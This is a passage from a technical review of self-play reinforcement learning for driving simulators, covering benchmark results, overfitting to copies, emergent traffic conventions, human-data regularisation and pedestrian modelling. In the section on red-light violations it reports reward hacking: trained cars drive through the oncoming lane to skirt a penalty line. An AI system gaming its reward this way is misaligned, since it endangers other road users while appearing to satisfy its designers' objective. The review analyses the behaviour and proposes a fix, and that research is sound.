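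Gigaflow's agents may also behave more alike than the table of weights suggests. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove recorded scenes with 200 random settings of the weights and looked for the weights that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The most influential was a preference for one side of the lane, followed by how close the agent had to get to its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six. Most of those scenes probably offered few chances to take a risk, but the agents may differ more in where they drive than in how dangerously they drive.

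### Scale and benchmark results

A full training run takes just under ten days on the eight GPUs. In that time the agents take a trillion steps and cover 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving at an average of 19 km/h. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run.

Some skills need most of that experience. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps, the agents drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only those on the right got through. All the agents merged reliably only after 100 billion.

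Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy zero-shot, meaning without training on the benchmarks' scenarios. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and include hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use 8- to 14-second excerpts from recorded traffic, with IDM cars in place of the recorded ones. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
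|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (the Val14 scenarios) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

It is impressive that one policy beat all the earlier systems, since their designers had trained or tuned each one for a single benchmark. The three results are not equally strong, though. Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's own, so CARLA tests unfamiliar traffic more than unfamiliar streets. The lead on nuPlan is under two points. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, but Gigaflow's underlying collision rate is also far lower, at 0.43% of scenes compared with 4.59% for the best earlier system.

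### Three million kilometres among copies

The figure of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from a different test, in which the policy drove every car. Each world had 50 agents, all with the same cautious weights, including the maximum penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, made the traffic lights regular, and let agents decide 15 times a second instead of about three. Each agent also perceived vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side than they were. Incidents occurred on average once every 17.5 years of driving.

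For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. Gigaflow's definition of an incident is stricter, since it includes minor collisions of the kind that police reports often leave out. But the human drivers shared the road with strangers, whereas every car that a Gigaflow agent met ran the same network with the same cautious settings, so each could rely on the others to behave as it would. The test also included no pedestrians or cyclists, since nothing in it was narrower than 1.5 m.

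The Waymax results give a rough idea of how much the policy's safety depends on the road users around it. The policy drove 44,097 scenes of 8 seconds, about 98 hours, and had 187 collisions. Counting only the five that the researchers judged avoidable and the policy's fault, it had one every 20 hours. Part of the gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years comes from the benchmark, which starts the car in the middle of busy scenes, some of them with sensor errors, but the gap is a factor of nearly 8,000.

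### PufferDrive

Gigaflow's results depend on fast, inexpensive simulation, which a series of open simulators has made available to smaller groups. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them by how many steps per second agents learn from on one consumer GPU. Nocturne ran at 2,000 steps per second, and training agents to reach 80% of their goals took about two days. GPUDrive raised the speed to 50,000 steps per second and cut the training time to 1.7 hours. PufferDrive runs at 320,000 steps per second and trains agents to the same level in four minutes. It reaches a near-perfect score on 10,000 recorded scenes in about 15 minutes, compared with a day for GPUDrive.

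A simulator's speed can be a misleading guide to training speed. *GPUDrive* (2024) reports over a million steps a second for simulation alone, but its own training programs ran at 30 million steps an hour, or about 8,300 a second.

PufferDrive is fast partly because it omits some features. Version 2.0 had no traffic lights or overpasses, and its developers listed reward conditioning as a planned feature. The Tartu group still chose PufferDrive for its attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, and made its own changes.

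Policies from PufferDrive also collided more often among other road users than among copies of themselves. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 20 billion steps with only a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. On 10,000 unseen scenes, the collision rate was 1.0% when the policy controlled everyone and 2.7% when the other road users replayed human recordings. Some of the extra collisions were unavoidable, because a replayed car will drive into the back of anyone in its way, but at-fault collisions alone came to 2.1%. When the researchers also penalised the policy for acting differently from a network trained to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%.

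Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, conclude that pure self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. They tested a PufferDrive policy in 1,000 highly interactive scenes, scoring a scene zero if the policy caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. The policy averaged 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 38.8 among replayed human trajectories.

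The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. A rule-based planner in the same table, which had no training opponents to overfit to, fell from 29.1 to 24.0 to 20.6 across the same three kinds of traffic. Between copies and replayed humans, the self-play policy fell 35% and the rule-based planner fell 29%, so most of the self-play policy's drop may reflect harder traffic. The self-play policy also trained with one fixed reward, so the experiment does not test Gigaflow's remedy of varied and hidden reward weights.

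Distelzweig and colleagues used reward conditioning to build the test traffic. They made aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one trained network by changing only the reward weights. Every planner they tested scored lower among the cautious drivers than among the aggressive ones. Slow traffic may have kept the planners from reaching their goals in time, in which case the lower scores are weak evidence of danger.

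### TerraZero

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow because its streets are variants of a few synthetic maps, its scenes contain only policy-driven agents and motionless boxes, and its pedestrians and trucks move like cars. Their own simulator, which the company Applied Intuition released in July 2026, takes road layouts from real map data and fills them with invented traffic, without using any of the recorded movements.

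Much of that traffic follows rules or scripts rather than the policy being trained. The learning cars share the road with IDM cars that can switch between assertive and cautious driving, cars that follow a rule-based planner, parked vehicles, roadworks and crash sites. Scripted pedestrians cross at crosswalks, alone or in groups, and others step out in the middle of a block. Wu and colleagues add all these partly to stop the policy from learning behaviour that works only among copies of itself. They keep Gigaflow's random reward weights, and they hide the destination from 30% of the learning cars so that the policy does not rely on it too heavily.

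On nuPlan's Val14 scenarios, TerraZero scored 94.2 and Gigaflow 93.8. TerraZero scored higher for avoiding at-fault collisions, 99.0 against 98.4, but made slightly less progress. Its lead was larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes that its designers changed to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and awkward overtaking. There TerraZero scored 70.9, against 63.7 for the best earlier system, a rule-based planner that compares 60 candidate paths at every step. On a larger set of 335 such scenes, TerraZero scored 71.3.

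TerraZero's tests resembled its training more closely than Gigaflow's tests resembled Gigaflow's training. TerraZero's policy trained on nuPlan maps among IDM cars, and both benchmarks also use nuPlan maps and IDM cars. Wu and colleagues point out that the InterPlan scenes resemble ones the policy has practised. Practising such scenes is a sensible way to prepare a car for roadworks and jaywalkers, but the score does not show how the policy would handle a hazard that nobody had thought to include in training.

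An experiment in the same paper also weakens the case for real maps. It compared policies trained on different map sources by testing each on the other sources. The policy trained on just five synthetic CARLA towns scored within 0.02 of the best policy's average on both realism and safety, each measured from 0 to 1. Another policy, trained only on right-hand traffic in US cities, drove about as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training had included Singapore. The random variation in traffic, vehicles and rewards seems to matter more than the source of the maps, although each comparison used only about 100 scenes.

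TerraZero's speed advantage over Gigaflow is also smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues report 2.8 million agent steps a second for TerraZero on a machine with eight GPUs and list Gigaflow at 530,000, but Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million with its sample filter on. Each Gigaflow step also covers 0.3 seconds of driving, compared with 0.1 for TerraZero. Gigaflow therefore simulates about 360,000 seconds of driving per second and TerraZero about 280,000, though TerraZero's shorter steps let its agents react sooner.

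### Choosing what to practise

Gigaflow discards most of the experience it simulates. A curriculum is meant to avoid this waste by choosing which scenes to simulate. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) describes a curriculum for GPUDrive that scores each scene after the agents have driven it and replays high-scoring scenes more often. It also replays scenes it has not used for a while, because their scores go out of date as the policy changes.

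One of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents in the scene that reach their goals. It peaks at 0.25 when half succeed. A scene where 99% succeed scores about 0.01, and one where nobody succeeds scores zero, since the agents would learn little from either. Another score compares the best result so far in a scene with the critic's current estimate for that scene.

With 1,000 training scenes, agents trained with the curriculum reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps sooner than those trained with uniform sampling, and training time fell by 77%. The best versions reduced the number of steps by more than 55% with 10,000 scenes and by 72% with 80,000. Updating the scores took about 1% of the training time. At the largest scale, a much simpler rule of favouring the scenes with the most vehicles did equally well, although it was clearly worse with 1,000 scenes.

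Crowded scenes may stay useful for so long because self-play changes them. When an update improves some of the agents, their paths change and create new conflicts for the others. This non-stationarity makes multi-agent learning unstable, but it also keeps giving the agents new problems to practise on.

The 99% success rate can include agents that hit another car on the way, because success means reaching the goal and a collision does not end the episode. A stricter version of the p(1 − p) score counts only agents that arrive without colliding or leaving the road, but it affects only which scenes are chosen. The curriculum therefore speeds up learning without changing the reward. It also did not make the agents drive more like people, since uniform sampling scored higher on measures of how naturally the cars kept to the road layout.

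## How self-play driving departs from traffic rules and human habits

Self-play rewards agents for coordinating with one another, even if they do it differently from people. Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line reach a junction at the same moment. Under the traffic code, the main-road car has priority. But the junction has the same structure as the merge game, so if the rewards cover only progress and collisions, a network that drives both cars may settle on either order, or on a convention people would not recognise as a rule, such as letting the faster car go first. Any of these works between cars that run the same network, but a convention that lets the side-road car go first fails when a human on the main road drives on, expecting that car to wait.

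In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) used self-play to train agents in a small traffic game where ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals. Agents from some training runs kept to one side of the road, while agents from other runs kept to the opposite side. Each group did well by itself but badly when mixed with the other. Self-play's record in Go is a poor guide here because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. Lerer and Peysakhovich also point out that training with varied partners makes a policy more robust but does not teach it which convention the outside world uses.

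Some familiar rules do appear without anyone writing them into the reward. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for reaching their destinations quickly without crashing, and gave them a traffic signal with three values that had no preset meaning. The agents learned to use the signal to take turns, and the researchers inferred which value meant red from how the agents drove. Agents obeyed the signal more when the roads were crowded and their sensors were noisy. Those that could see one another clearly needed it less and crossed on red more often.

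### The streets of Tartu

Large-scale self-play usually assumes near-perfect sight, but Pal and colleagues found evidence that traffic rules are least likely to emerge under that condition. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, published in August 2026, looked for such rules on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, in a square 200 m across, along with parked cars and pedestrians who walk along fixed paths. The rewards follow Gigaflow's, with random weights for each agent. Agents are penalised for crossing a red light but not a give-way line, because the map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and the researchers did not want cars to stop at empty junctions.

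The researchers trained two small networks, each on one GPU for eight to ten days. The Transformer, which drove better on most measures, was trained on 57 years of driving and the other network on 630, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow. Each has about a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters. For the tests, the researchers set every penalty weight to its maximum, so the failures below occurred at the policy's most cautious setting.

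On three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, and Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. The Transformer lost most of its points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck, and breaking rules at lights and stop signs. Its collision record was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, with 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision over three runs of every route. On Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%.

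The policy got stuck partly because it did not follow driving conventions. It would pull out to pass a stopped vehicle while another was coming the other way, and both would brake in time but then stay where they were. The Tartu group lists too much reliance on other drivers' cooperation among the likely causes of its low scores.

### Bad rewards and mismatched rules

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and 117 stop-sign violations. Sorting these by cause distinguishes violations caused by faults in the reward from those caused by differences between the training and benchmark rules.

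| What the car did | Share | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line before the light turned red, but had not fully entered the junction | 84% of red-light cases | CARLA counts this as a violation and the training did not |
| Went round the red line through the oncoming lane | 16% of red-light cases | Loophole in the reward |
| Drove past a stop sign with nobody to give way to | 62% of stop-sign cases | Training treated stop signs as give-way signs |
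| Gave way, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% of stop-sign cases | No reward for stopping at the line |
| Failed to give way and created danger | 14% of stop-sign cases | No reward for giving way |

The oncoming-lane trick is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and it penalises any car that touches the line. The line does not reach across the oncoming lane, so a car can swing onto the wrong side of the road, pass the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. The reward also penalises driving against the traffic, but by at most 0.025 per tenth of a second. If the full penalty applies throughout the detour, two seconds on the wrong side add up to a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for crossing the line.

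In about 18 of the 110 cases, the car avoids a red light by driving through oncoming traffic. This is the more worrying kind of failure because it is dangerous under any definition of a violation, while a different definition would remove most of the other cases. The researchers suggest a further penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

Their explanation for the 84% is plausible but incomplete. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet it ran almost no red lights on the same routes. Prior exposure to CARLA's maps may have helped Gigaflow.

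In 20% of the 56 failures the group examined in Waymax, another vehicle appeared directly in front of the ego vehicle or inside it, a simulator problem that no driving policy could do much about. In most of the rest, the policy was at fault, for example by clipping the road edge or leaving too little room when passing.

### Who gives way

To test right of way, the researchers staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The same policy drove both cars and avoided every collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

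The policy receives these lines as input, but they have almost no effect on its driving. It determines which car goes first in some other way, probably from the cars' speeds and positions. The absence of collisions is reassuring only when both drivers use that method.

The crosswalk tests used 64 scenes. When a pedestrian stood waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the car stopped in 14%, passed in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in the other 71%.

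*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* counts passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, for a total of 85%. That seems generous, because a car that passes behind a pedestrian relies on them to keep walking. The pedestrians in training always did, since nothing could make them leave their paths, so the policy had no reason to allow for someone who stops halfway or turns back. The policy also receives no label that distinguishes people from vehicles, because the group's real perception system does not provide one. A person waiting at the kerb appears in the network's input as a small stationary object, which may help explain why the car so often drove past.

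A reward could discourage some of this behaviour, and the researchers propose a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Giving way at a junction is harder to reward because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way, so they suggest learning it from human driving.

### Unfamiliar traffic after 100 billion steps

A policy can also misjudge drivers who break no rules but have different habits. The benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026 tests only this kind of error, because it has no traffic lights or stop signs. Its overall scores are hard to interpret because they combine safety with progress and comfort. The at-fault collision rates are clearer, and the table gives them on the 1,000 highly interactive scenes for the self-play policy and for a rule-based planner that chooses among 15 ways of following its lane. SMART is a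 network trained to imitate recorded traffic.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 3.1% |

When the surrounding traffic changes from copies to IDM vehicles, the self-play policy's collisions rise eightfold, while the rule-based planner's roughly double. Harder traffic alone would not explain that difference, so these figures are better evidence of overfitting than the overall scores. However, the rule-based planner's low collision rates partly reflect overly cautious driving. It reached its goal in 17% to 35% of scenes, compared with 64% to 97% for the self-play policy.

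The self-play policy had more difficulty with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones. It trained among cars that hurried to their goals, and it may have learned to drive as if the car ahead will keep moving. If so, it would have particular difficulty with learner drivers or anyone looking for a parking space. The log-replay figure is the least informative, because replayed cars cannot react and the benchmark counts every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the ego vehicle's fault.

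Distelzweig and colleagues also tested whether longer training closes the gap. They trained policies for 10¹¹ agent steps under two rewards and evaluated them at intervals. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one added terms for comfort, lane position, direction and speed, much as Gigaflow's does. With the simple reward, collisions among copies of a policy stayed near zero throughout training. Collisions in IDM traffic were about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily with training, and the complex reward widened the gap between the two settings.

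More detailed rewards and more practice therefore did not teach the policy to handle unfamiliar drivers. But the experiment ran for only a tenth of Gigaflow's trillion steps, and neither policy had random reward weights, which the researchers credit with narrowing the gap.

Their remedy is a hybrid in which the rule-based planner drives until all 15 of its options look unacceptable. The self-play policy then proposes eight actions, and the system simulates each for a second and picks the best. The at-fault collision rate fell from 4.0% to 0.5% in IDM traffic, but only from 21.2% to 14.6% in log replay.

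### A penalty for straying from human driving

Another fix uses recorded driving to steer self-play towards human conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a second training goal that rewarded agents for matching a few observed actions of the group they were about to join. In the traffic game, this was usually enough for agents to choose the group's side of the road, but imitating the same observations without self-play was not. The agents needed the data only to identify the group's equilibrium, because they learned how to drive through self-play.

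Human-regularised PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, applies the idea to driving in two steps.

1. A network learns to predict what a human driver would do in each recorded situation. This is behavioural cloning, and the result, τ, then stays fixed.
2. A new policy π learns by self-play with PPO, and pays a penalty wherever its action probabilities differ from those of τ.

The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

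KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a | o) · log [ τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ]

In the give-way example, suppose the human model waits with probability 0.9 and a self-play policy with the opposite convention waits with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log 9 − 0.1 · log 9, or about 1.76. With λ = 0.075, the value in the 2026 version of the method, the penalty is about 0.13. A policy that waits 90% of the time incurs no penalty. The penalty is too weak to make a car imitate a human when that would cause a crash, but where two conventions earn the same reward, a small penalty early in training can determine which one the policy learns.

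The clone can make predictions in any situation the new policy reaches, including ones that no human driver recorded. This makes it more useful than the recordings alone, although its predictions become less reliable as the policy moves further from the recorded situations.

The 2024 experiments were small. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the simulator was slow, taking five days to run 140 million steps on 200 scenes.

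### SPACeR's reference model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the clone with a much stronger reference model. This model has 3.2 million parameters, was trained on about 500,000 recorded scenes, and uses information from the whole scene to predict what each driver will do. The self-play policy has 65,000 parameters and uses only information about its own surroundings. Both assign probabilities to the same 200 short movements, so the program can compare the probabilities directly.

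SPACeR gives the policy an extra reward for each action, equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave it. It also adds a KL penalty in the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ τ), with the reference model as τ. This direction lets a policy commit more readily to one human habit when people are divided. If half of drivers would go at a junction and half would wait, and the policy goes 99% of the time, the divergence in the earlier formula is 1.61, because the policy rarely waits and people often do. In SPACeR's direction it is 0.64, because going is a common human choice.

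In tests on recorded Waymo scenes, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716, and the best pure imitation model 0.766. SPACeR's policy had fewer collisions than the imitation models and ran about ten times as fast.

Nearly all the benefit came from the KL penalty. With only the probability reward added, realism was 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 from training with neither signal. That reward favours whichever action is most likely, so the policies lost their variety, whereas the KL penalty preserved it. When Chang and colleagues kept the penalty but dropped the reward for reaching the goal, realism rose slightly.

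The realism metric measures how closely simulated driving matches a recording, rather than how safe it is. When sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, simulated cars that avoided the collision scored lower.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

SPACeR relied on a very large collection of recordings. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little recorded driving would be enough. They went back to the simple clone, trained versions of it on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, and repeated the self-play training with each version. The table gives collision rates on unseen scenes. The last column is for a model trained on the same recordings by imitation alone.

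| Human driving used | Among copies | Log replay, all | Log replay, at fault | Imitation only, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of self-play with 30 minutes of recordings. When an imitation model trained on 30 minutes of recordings controlled every car, only 28% of drives reached their goal without a collision or leaving the road. The success rate was 97% for the policy trained against that model.

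Beyond 30 minutes, more human data did not reduce at-fault collisions. The rates of 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.8% are within one another's margins of error. Total collisions kept falling, however, from 2.0% to 1.4%. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with the first 30 minutes and then stopped improving, probably because the clone itself limited it. The policy also left the road more often with human data, in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of it compared with 0.6% with none.

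With human data, the remaining crashes were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. This was partly because the policy took more time to finish its drives, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 seconds for plain self-play, where discounting favored finishing sooner. It also kept longer following distances and cut in less.

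The method uses more real traffic data than the 30 minutes of human driving, because its self-play scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 nine-second recordings, or 125 hours in all. With only 10 of those scenes, the at-fault rate was 14% even with the 30-minute clone. Road layouts and positions are much cheaper to collect than good human driving, but developers could not expect the same result in a city where they lacked that data.

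The gains also shrank in difficult traffic. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate in log replay was 4.9% without human data and 2.6% with 30 minutes of it. Among IDM cars in the same scenes, the rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes and 3.6% with three hours, so the longer recording was barely better than none.

Log replay can also make a policy look better than it is if the policy has simply adapted to replayed traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault rate in log replay fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, the lowest in the study. The same policies had a higher rate, 0.8% to 1.2%, when driving among copies of themselves.

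None of these experiments tests whether human data would fix the failures in Tartu. The policy in the 2026 study receives information about lanes, road edges and other road users, but not traffic lights, stop signs or crosswalks. The study's clone therefore learns from drivers who stopped at red lights, but it can't observe the lights. Fixing the Tartu policy with human data would require adding those features to the clone's inputs. It would probably also require recordings from Tartu, because the Waymo data come from American cities and drivers' habits at crosswalks vary by place.

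## Pedestrians and cyclists as learning agents

The designer of a traffic simulator has to decide how pedestrians and cyclists behave, and a car trained among them adapts to that behavior. In the Tartu simulator, pedestrians kept to fixed paths whatever the car did, and the car learned to pass close behind them. The main options for modeling pedestrians and cyclists are fixed paths, social-force models, policies learned from recordings, and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

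### Four ways to simulate a pedestrian

Pedestrians on fixed paths do not react to the car, and they are more common than simulators' labels suggest. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, whose "reactive" mode makes the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) but has pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. Like the Tartu car, a car trained in such traffic learns that people hold their course whatever it does.

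The social-force model, which Helbing and Molnár introduced in 1995, treats a pedestrian as a particle that other people and obstacles push around. In a common form, the pedestrian's acceleration is

(v₀ − v) / k + Σ A · e^(−d/B)

where v₀ is the velocity the pedestrian wants, v the current velocity and k the time they take to adjust. The sum adds a push away from each nearby object at distance d, with A and B setting its strength and range. If A is 5 m/s² and B is 1 m, a car 4 m away hardly matters (0.09 m/s²), but at 1 m it pushes with 1.8 m/s². According to the review *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), models usually give vehicles a different strength or range from people, and some also account for a vehicle's size and shape.

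This pedestrian does react, but always by moving away, so a car rewarded for progress can learn to clear a path by driving at people. *A Multi-State Social Force Based Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, Redmill and Özgüner, 2020) makes the reaction less one-sided by adding a decision about when to start crossing. The pedestrian steps out only if the gap in traffic is long enough, and the simulations include encounters where the car yields and others where the pedestrian does.

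Training a car against a pedestrian simulated with a social-force model also creates situations that the model's designers did not plan for. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) notes that existing models mostly cover pedestrians in front of a vehicle, but a car that has not yet learned to drive often ends up beside a pedestrian. The pedestrian model therefore needed an extension before training could work.

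A policy learned from recordings reacts as the recorded people did, as long as the situation resembles one in the recordings. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, show how this goes wrong with little data. They trained networks to copy the pedestrian and the driver in 34 encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds, then used the copies to simulate the same encounters. After six seconds, the simulated positions were off by 11.5 m on average. In one case, the simulated driver passed the crossing and then braked to a halt with nobody in front. A car trained among such copies would learn to cope with their mistakes as well as with human habits. More data would help, but close calls are rare in any recording.

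Changing the model of other road users can also change a planner's score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with cars whose reactions are learned from data. On hard scenes, one leading rule-based planner's score fell from 75 to 67.

A pedestrian or cyclist trained by reinforcement learning reacts in whatever way earns it the most reward, so the designer's choice of reward largely determines what the car learns from it. This includes the pedestrians controlled by Gigaflow's shared policy. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (2023) makes the pedestrian an adversary. A car trained against an adversary has reason to be wary of everyone near the kerb, whereas a car trained among pedestrians that have learned to wait for cars has reason to keep going.

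### An early game at an unmarked crossing

In *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert believed they were the first to train a car and a pedestrian together in this way. They presented the work at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2022.

One car approaches an unmarked crossing at 30 to 50 km/h, and is between 1 and 5 seconds away when the episode begins. One pedestrian at the roadside chooses every tenth of a second whether to wait or walk. Neither has priority. Each loses 0.01 points per step until it reaches its goal, and 10 points for a collision, so the penalty for a crash equals the penalty for 100 seconds of delay. Each learns with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each treats the other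 as part of the environment.

To imitate human misjudgement, the simulator multiplies the pedestrian's readings by a random factor. At the highest noise level, the pedestrian often perceives a time-to-collision of 3 seconds as anything from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds. For comparison, Trumpp and colleagues trained a second car against a pedestrian with a fixed rule, which is to walk whenever the time-to-collision appears to be at least 3 seconds.

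At the two lowest noise levels, neither version had any collisions (all figures are medians over eight training runs). With the fixed-rule pedestrian, 0.135% of episodes ended in a collision at the highest noise level. With the learning pedestrian, the rate peaked at 0.125% at medium noise and then fell, even though the pedestrian's judgement was getting worse. The pedestrian had begun to step out recklessly and rely on the car to stop, and the car coped because a pedestrian who nearly always walks is easy to predict. Trumpp and colleagues connect this recklessness with Adam Millard-Ball's idea of "crosswalk chicken", in which people who know that automated cars will stop for them have little reason to wait.

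The car trained with a fixed-rule pedestrian did at least as well as the co-trained car, except at the highest noise level. Trumpp and colleagues still expect the co-trained car to do better on real streets because it has encountered a wider range of behaviour. That may be right, but each car was tested only with the kind of pedestrian it had trained with, so a better result could be due to an easier pedestrian rather than a better car.

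### Why simulated pedestrians need bodies

Trumpp and colleagues suspected that their pedestrian behaved somewhat like a person, but did not compare it with real pedestrians. Wang and colleagues made that comparison, using the 34 encounters from Leeds. They trained a pedestrian and a driver together. Each earned 40 points for getting across, minus half a point per second, and lost 40 for a collision. The driver also lost 30 for failing to yield at the crossing.

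In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a pedestrian with perfect eyesight who could change speed instantly always crossed first, even in encounters where the real pedestrian had let the car go. There was no penalty for dashing across, so the pedestrian had no need to negotiate. Wang and colleagues then added physical limits. The pedestrian could change speed only from one step to the next and was penalized for the effort, and the driver's acceleration lagged behind the driver's decisions. With these limits, the car sometimes went first, though drivers who yielded braked too early and too sharply. Blurring both agents' vision made the braking gentler. The pedestrian in this last version also learned to look towards the oncoming car, although looking was not rewarded.

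Average position error was 5.2 m with no limits on the simulated pedestrian, 4.6 m with limits on vision only, 5.6 m with limits on movement only and 2.9 m with both. The improvement seems real, since the ranking held when Wang and colleagues fitted the models to two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. But even in the best model, the pedestrian usually crossed first in encounters where the real car had gone first. A car trained with this simulated pedestrian would encounter too few people who wait, which is probably safer than encountering too many. The study also covers only one pedestrian and one car at a time, at a single crossing.

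### Twelve pedestrians and a hidden trait

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (May 2026) trained one car together with 12 pedestrians on a 120 m by 120 m map with a crossroads, a T-junction and six crosswalks. Each episode lasts up to 50 seconds. The car has to reach a goal at no more than 30 km/h, and it counts as a collision if the car's centre comes within 1.5 m of a pedestrian's centre.

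A scripted planner sets each pedestrian's route, and a learned policy controls only whether they go or wait. When a pedestrian goes, the simulator randomly selects whether they use the crosswalk or jaywalk. The probability of jaywalking is 0.25 times a personal trait, which the simulator draws between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode. The car cannot observe this trait.

Knowing how reckless a pedestrian is would not help the car much, though. Even the most reckless quarter of pedestrians jaywalked in only 21.6% of their crossings, so the car still could not tell whether one would jaywalk until the simulation made its random draw. Real pedestrians often give some warning, such as a glance over the shoulder or a change of pace, but in this simulation the uncertainty comes more from the random draw than from hidden intentions that a better driver could read.

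Training used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO with centralised training and decentralised execution, and ran for 655 million steps. The critic's input includes the traits, and it learns from a reward that is half the car's and half the pedestrians' average, which gives the car and the pedestrians a partly shared objective.

The car gains 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 for a collision, with smaller penalties for offences such as speeding near an occupied crosswalk or a jaywalker. Pedestrians gain 2 points per metre of progress and 5 per waypoint, and lose 25 for a collision. They also gain 0.3 points for waiting when the car approaches fast.

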